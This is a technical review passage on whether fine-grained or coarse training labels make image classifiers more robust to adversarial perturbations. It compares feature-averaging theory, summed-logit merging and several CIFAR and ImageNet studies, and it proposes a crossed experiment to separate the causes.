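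This agrees with the direction of the 2020 result, but the size of the gap depends on the architecture. The single network was a ResNet-34, while the two-stage classifier used smaller ResNet-10s. A single ten-label ResNet-10 reached 77.4%, which leaves a gap of only about two points. With TRADES training, the original gap was 1.5 points. On a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100, it was about ten points under both kinds of training, and on the full CIFAR-100 it nearly disappeared. The training attack could explain these gaps too, because the single networks also trained against errors within a group. Other experiments have found that finer labels improve robustness.

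## Whether finer training labels help or harm robustness

Ordinary training with two labels can produce a fragile classifier even when a much more robust one exists for the same task. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging* for a simple network and artificial data, and also prove that finer labels solve the problem. Qian and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since their dog classifiers were more robust with fewer labels, but they used adversarial training rather than ordinary training.

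### Averaged features

Li and colleagues study data in which each input is the centre of one of k clusters plus random noise. The centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of values in each input (not a distance, as elsewhere). The clusters form two groups of similar size. With ten clusters, for example, five might be kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle, and the task is to tell animals from vehicles.

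The network has one layer of hidden units, half of which raise the score for "animal" and half the score for "vehicle". Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. With two labels, inputs from all five animal clusters push an "animal" unit in the same way, so nothing makes it specialise in one cluster. If the initial weights are small, every "animal" unit ends up with weights close to a multiple of the sum of the five animal centres, an outcome called feature averaging.

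The averaged network classifies unaltered inputs almost perfectly but is easy to attack, because its scores depend on every centre at once. Let A be the sum of the animal centres and V the sum of the vehicle centres. Near an animal input, the lead of "animal" over "vehicle" is proportional to A · x − V · x, which equals d if the input is exactly at an animal centre. Suppose an attacker subtracts ε times every animal centre and adds ε times every vehicle centre. This change has length ε√(kd) and lowers the lead by εkd. The lead reaches zero at ε = 1/k, so the distance to the boundary is

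√(kd) / k = √(d/k)

With a separate label for each cluster, gradient descent aligns each score's weights with a single centre. To turn the animal into a vehicle, the attacker now has to make one vehicle cluster's score overtake the score of the animal's own cluster. The linear distance formula applies, with a lead of d and a weight difference of length √(2d):

d / √(2d) = √(d/2)

This distance doesn't shrink as the number of clusters grows. Li and colleagues prove the same pattern for noisy inputs. After two-label training, perturbations of order √(d/k) make nearly every answer wrong. After training on cluster labels, nearly every answer stays correct under perturbations of order √d. No classifier can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

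The proof merges the clusters by summing probabilities, which gives nearly the same boundary as the highest-score rule once the scores are large. Summing logits is much less robust, because the attacker can again spread the change over many directions by raising all the vehicle scores together. In an idealised network whose weights match the centres, the distance falls to √(2d/(k + 2)). The table gives the distances for an input at a cluster centre, with two equal groups and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

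| Clusters | Two labels | Cluster labels, highest score | Cluster labels, summed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39.2 | 7.8 |

With ten clusters, summing logits removes about three quarters of the advantage of finer labels.

### Limits of the proof

The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which would mean ten billion dimensions for ten clusters if one ignores constants. Li and colleagues don't claim that this many are necessary, and in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training inputs, the weights still followed the predicted pattern. They also saw averaging in a CIFAR-10 network when they replaced its last layer with two new ones and trained only those. But the rest of that network was pretrained on CIFAR-10, presumably with all ten labels, so this test shows averaging only in the last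 layers.

Finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that picks the correct cluster almost every time but fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). The weights for each cluster's score are that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its group. An input's own cluster still gets the highest score, so the training loss is close to zero. Gradient descent on cluster labels happens to find a more robust solution.

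Training with two labels doesn't rule out robustness either, since a robust two-label network exists for the same data. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find it, but adversarial training might, because an averaging network has a high loss on perturbed inputs. The proof covers only ordinary training, so it doesn't conflict with the results of Qian and colleagues.

### Deep networks with ordinary training

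To test the effect on images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch with either ten labels or two. For handwritten digits, the two labels were odd and even. For CIFAR-10, one label covered the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and the other covered the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). They reduced the ten-label network's outputs to two by summing the logits in each group, then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent at several ℓ2 budgets. On both datasets, the network trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy as the budget increased.

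*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that coarse labels lead to boundaries that are too simple. In its example, one class consists of small discs of points around (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other of discs around (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A straight line between the two rows separates the classes but passes about 0.35 from every centre, whereas a staircase can stay 0.5 away. A network with a separate label for each disc must also separate discs of the same class, which a single line cannot do. In experiments on data of this kind, training with separate labels gave a larger margin than ordinary training with two labels, and adversarial training with two labels gave the largest.

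They then trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100 and another on its 20 coarse labels, again merging the fine labels by summing logits. When both networks were attacked with projected gradient descent, the fine-label network made fewer errors at every perturbation budget.

Both papers show these comparisons as curves and give no exact figures in the text, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even the more robust networks are fragile, since the all-target attack of Ma and colleagues fooled ordinarily trained networks on almost every picture.

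Summing logits could have distorted both results. The groups are all the same size, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the merged answer, although it would for "dog" and "not dog". In the idealised network above, summed logits make the fine-label network look less robust than it is. They could also make it look more robust if the attack used the cross-entropy loss, because adding up five logits can produce a lead so large that the loss's gradient vanishes through rounding, as in the tests of Yu and colleagues. Repeating the attack with the highest-score rule and a loss based on score differences would show which effect is larger.

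### An argument from the number of classes

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, cites another argument for fine labels. By its account, *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that the number of changes needed for a successful attack is proportional to the number of classes, at least for networks made up of linear pieces. The survey concludes that fine labels make such networks more robust.

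This is weak support, because the argument concerns Hamming distance (ℓ0), the number of pixels that change. Where a network is linear, an attacker who can change as many pixels as there are classes can generally set every score to any value, as long as the change stays within the linear region and the pixel range. But the attacker rarely needs to control every score to make one wrong class win, so the number of classes is only an upper limit on how many pixels must change. The number actually needed could stay the same as classes are added. The argument also concerns a network's own classes, not its answers after those classes are merged.

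### Separately fitted linear models

For a linear model such as logistic regression, one can compute the distance to the nearest decision boundary exactly instead of relying on an attack. Nanda and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the fine and coarse labels of CIFAR-100. The median distance was 0.10 with the 100 fine labels and 0.06 with the 20 coarse labels.

Merging the classes of a single fixed model cannot reduce the distance, by the merging inequality. The smaller distance with coarse labels does not contradict this, because the two regressions have different weights. Fitting a new model to the coarse labels can put its boundaries closer to the pictures.

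The inequality also helps compare the two regressions on the coarse task. If the 100-class regression's answers were merged into the 20 groups, its median distance would be at least 0.10, which is two-thirds larger than the 0.06 of the regression fitted to the groups. This difference comes from what the regressions learned in training, and it favours fine labels.

The comparison assumes that both medians cover the same pictures. A linear model probably mislabels most CIFAR-100 pictures, so the medians would be zero if each mislabelled picture counted as distance zero. If each one instead counts as the distance at which the model's predicted label changes, the inequality still holds for every picture. Leaving out mislabelled pictures would make the two medians cover different pictures, and the conclusion would be less certain.

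Fine labels may also help linear models more than deep networks. A regression trained on 20 groups assigns each group a single polyhedron, whereas one trained on 100 classes that are then merged into those groups can combine five polyhedra into a more complicated shape. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which fine labels improved the accuracy of a linear support vector machine for this reason but did not help a nonlinear one.

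### Accuracy on unaltered pictures

Chen and colleagues compared deep networks trained on fine labels with ones trained on coarse labels, but did not attack them. They replaced each predicted fine label with its group and measured accuracy on the coarse labels.

| Coarse question | Coarse training labels | Fine training labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 85.04% | 85.05% |
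| CIFAR-100, ten animal groups | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| ImageNet, dog or cat | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetable | 89.65% | 93.15% |

On CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet tasks, networks trained on fine labels with 40% of the images did better than networks trained on coarse labels with all of them. Robust accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes, so part of an advantage under attack could come from higher ordinary accuracy. This seems less likely to explain the CIFAR-100 result of Sanyal and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy on the same 20 groups, although the two papers used different networks.

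Fine labels don't always improve accuracy. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, trained small networks on two groups of four classes each and merged the fine labels by summing their probabilities. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, fine labels gave higher accuracy with few training images, and coarse labels gave higher accuracy with many. They found the same reversal on three other image datasets and on a set of measurements used to predict forest types. Adding hidden units favoured fine labels.

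These results fit those of Chen and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network had 11.1 million parameters for 50,000 training pictures, or about 220 per picture. In a network that large, learning the extra distinctions doesn't interfere with the coarse task. In the small networks of Pirovano and colleagues, the fine-label network lost its advantage as its accuracy on the training pictures began to fall, which suggests that it could no longer learn all the distinctions well.

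Adversarial training might make even a large network struggle to fit its training data. Sanyal and colleagues report that ResNet-50s had 99.98% accuracy on their unaltered training images after ordinary training, but only 86.03% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Finer labels could then do more harm than good. This would explain why Qian and colleagues found coarse labels better for adversarial training, but it extends Pirovano and colleagues' finding about ordinary accuracy to robustness, which they did not measure.

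They also found that whether fine labels help depends on how the classes are grouped. A network that separates cats and dogs from cars and trucks doesn't need a boundary between cats and dogs, but it does need one if cats are grouped with trucks and dogs with cars. They call the share of unnecessary boundaries "boundary redundancy", though they have no general way to measure it. Across three groupings of CIFAR-10 classes, fine labels never did better when redundancy was high and always did better when it was low. When redundancy was intermediate, fine labels did better only with few training pictures.

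### Why the results may differ

The table compares the designs. "PGD" is projected gradient descent.

| Study | Training | Groups | Merging rule | Attack | Score | Better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Adversarial | One CIFAR-10 class against nine | Highest score | PGD, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, distance | Coarse |
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary | Odd or even digits; five CIFAR-10 classes against five | Summed logits | PGD, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy | Fine |
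| Sanyal and colleagues | Ordinary | CIFAR-100, 20 groups of five | Summed logits | PGD | Error under attack | Fine |
| Nanda and colleagues | Ordinary, linear | CIFAR-100, 20 groups of five | None | None (exact) | Median distance | Fine, by the merging inequality |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary | Mostly related classes | Highest score | None | Accuracy | Fine, or no difference |
| Pirovano and colleagues | Ordinary, small networks | Four classes against four | Summed probabilities | None | Accuracy | Depends on data, size and grouping |

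The disagreement most likely comes from the training method. Every clear result in favour of fine labels comes from ordinary training, where averaging can occur and the loss doesn't penalise a boundary for being close to the data. Adversarial training does penalise this directly, so two-label networks may no longer need finer labels. Standard adversarial training also requires a ten-label network to resist errors that don't affect the coarse answer.

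The choice of grouping could also reverse the result. Averaged over all pictures, 20% of the wrong labels change the coarse answer for the dog question, compared with five out of nine, or 56%, for the CIFAR-10 groups of Li and colleagues. Their groups also separate cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, so a two-label network still has to learn some of the hardest distinctions. Both differences make their grouping more favourable to fine labels than the dog question is.

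The merging rule probably affects the size of the gap more than its direction. In the idealised network with ten clusters, fine labels still led by 22.6 to 17.5 under summed logits. But a deep network's logits are less orderly, so a small lead could reverse.

Three of the comparisons relied on a weak attack, which could also have reversed any of their results. Whether a study measured robust accuracy or distance seems to matter less, because Sanyal and colleagues' fine-label network did better at every perturbation budget, and Qian and colleagues' coarse-label networks did better on both measures.

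### A crossed experiment

To separate these causes, one could train the same architecture with each combination of labels and training method, then compare the networks on several coarse classification tasks. On CIFAR-10, these might be dog or not dog, animal or vehicle, and the mixed groups of Li and colleagues. Each training method needs one ten-label network, which works for all three tasks, and a separate two-label network for each task. With two training methods and five random initialisations, that makes 40 networks. The same minimum-norm attack and the highest-score rule should apply to all of them.

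The result for each question and training method is D_m − D₂, the mean distance of the merged ten-label network minus that of the two-label network. Suppose that, on the dog question, D_m is 0.14 and D₂ is 0.10 after ordinary training, while D_m is 0.70 and D₂ is 0.80 after adversarial training. The difference changes from +0.04 to −0.10, so the training method reverses the result. If the difference is instead negative for dogs and positive for the mixed groups under both training methods, the grouping reverses it. Scoring the same networks again with summed logits would show the effect of the merging rule without retraining.

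If the ten-label networks do worse only after adversarial training, the training attack may be responsible. To test this, three more ten-label networks could be trained from each initialisation, each only against the errors that matter for one question. This would show whether the attack is the cause.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Sanyal and colleagues used their artificial data to compare three of the four combinations of labels and training, leaving out fine labels with adversarial training. Pirovano and colleagues varied the grouping, the network size and the amount of data, but measured only ordinary accuracy. The dog question still needs a measurement of distance for Qian and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks.
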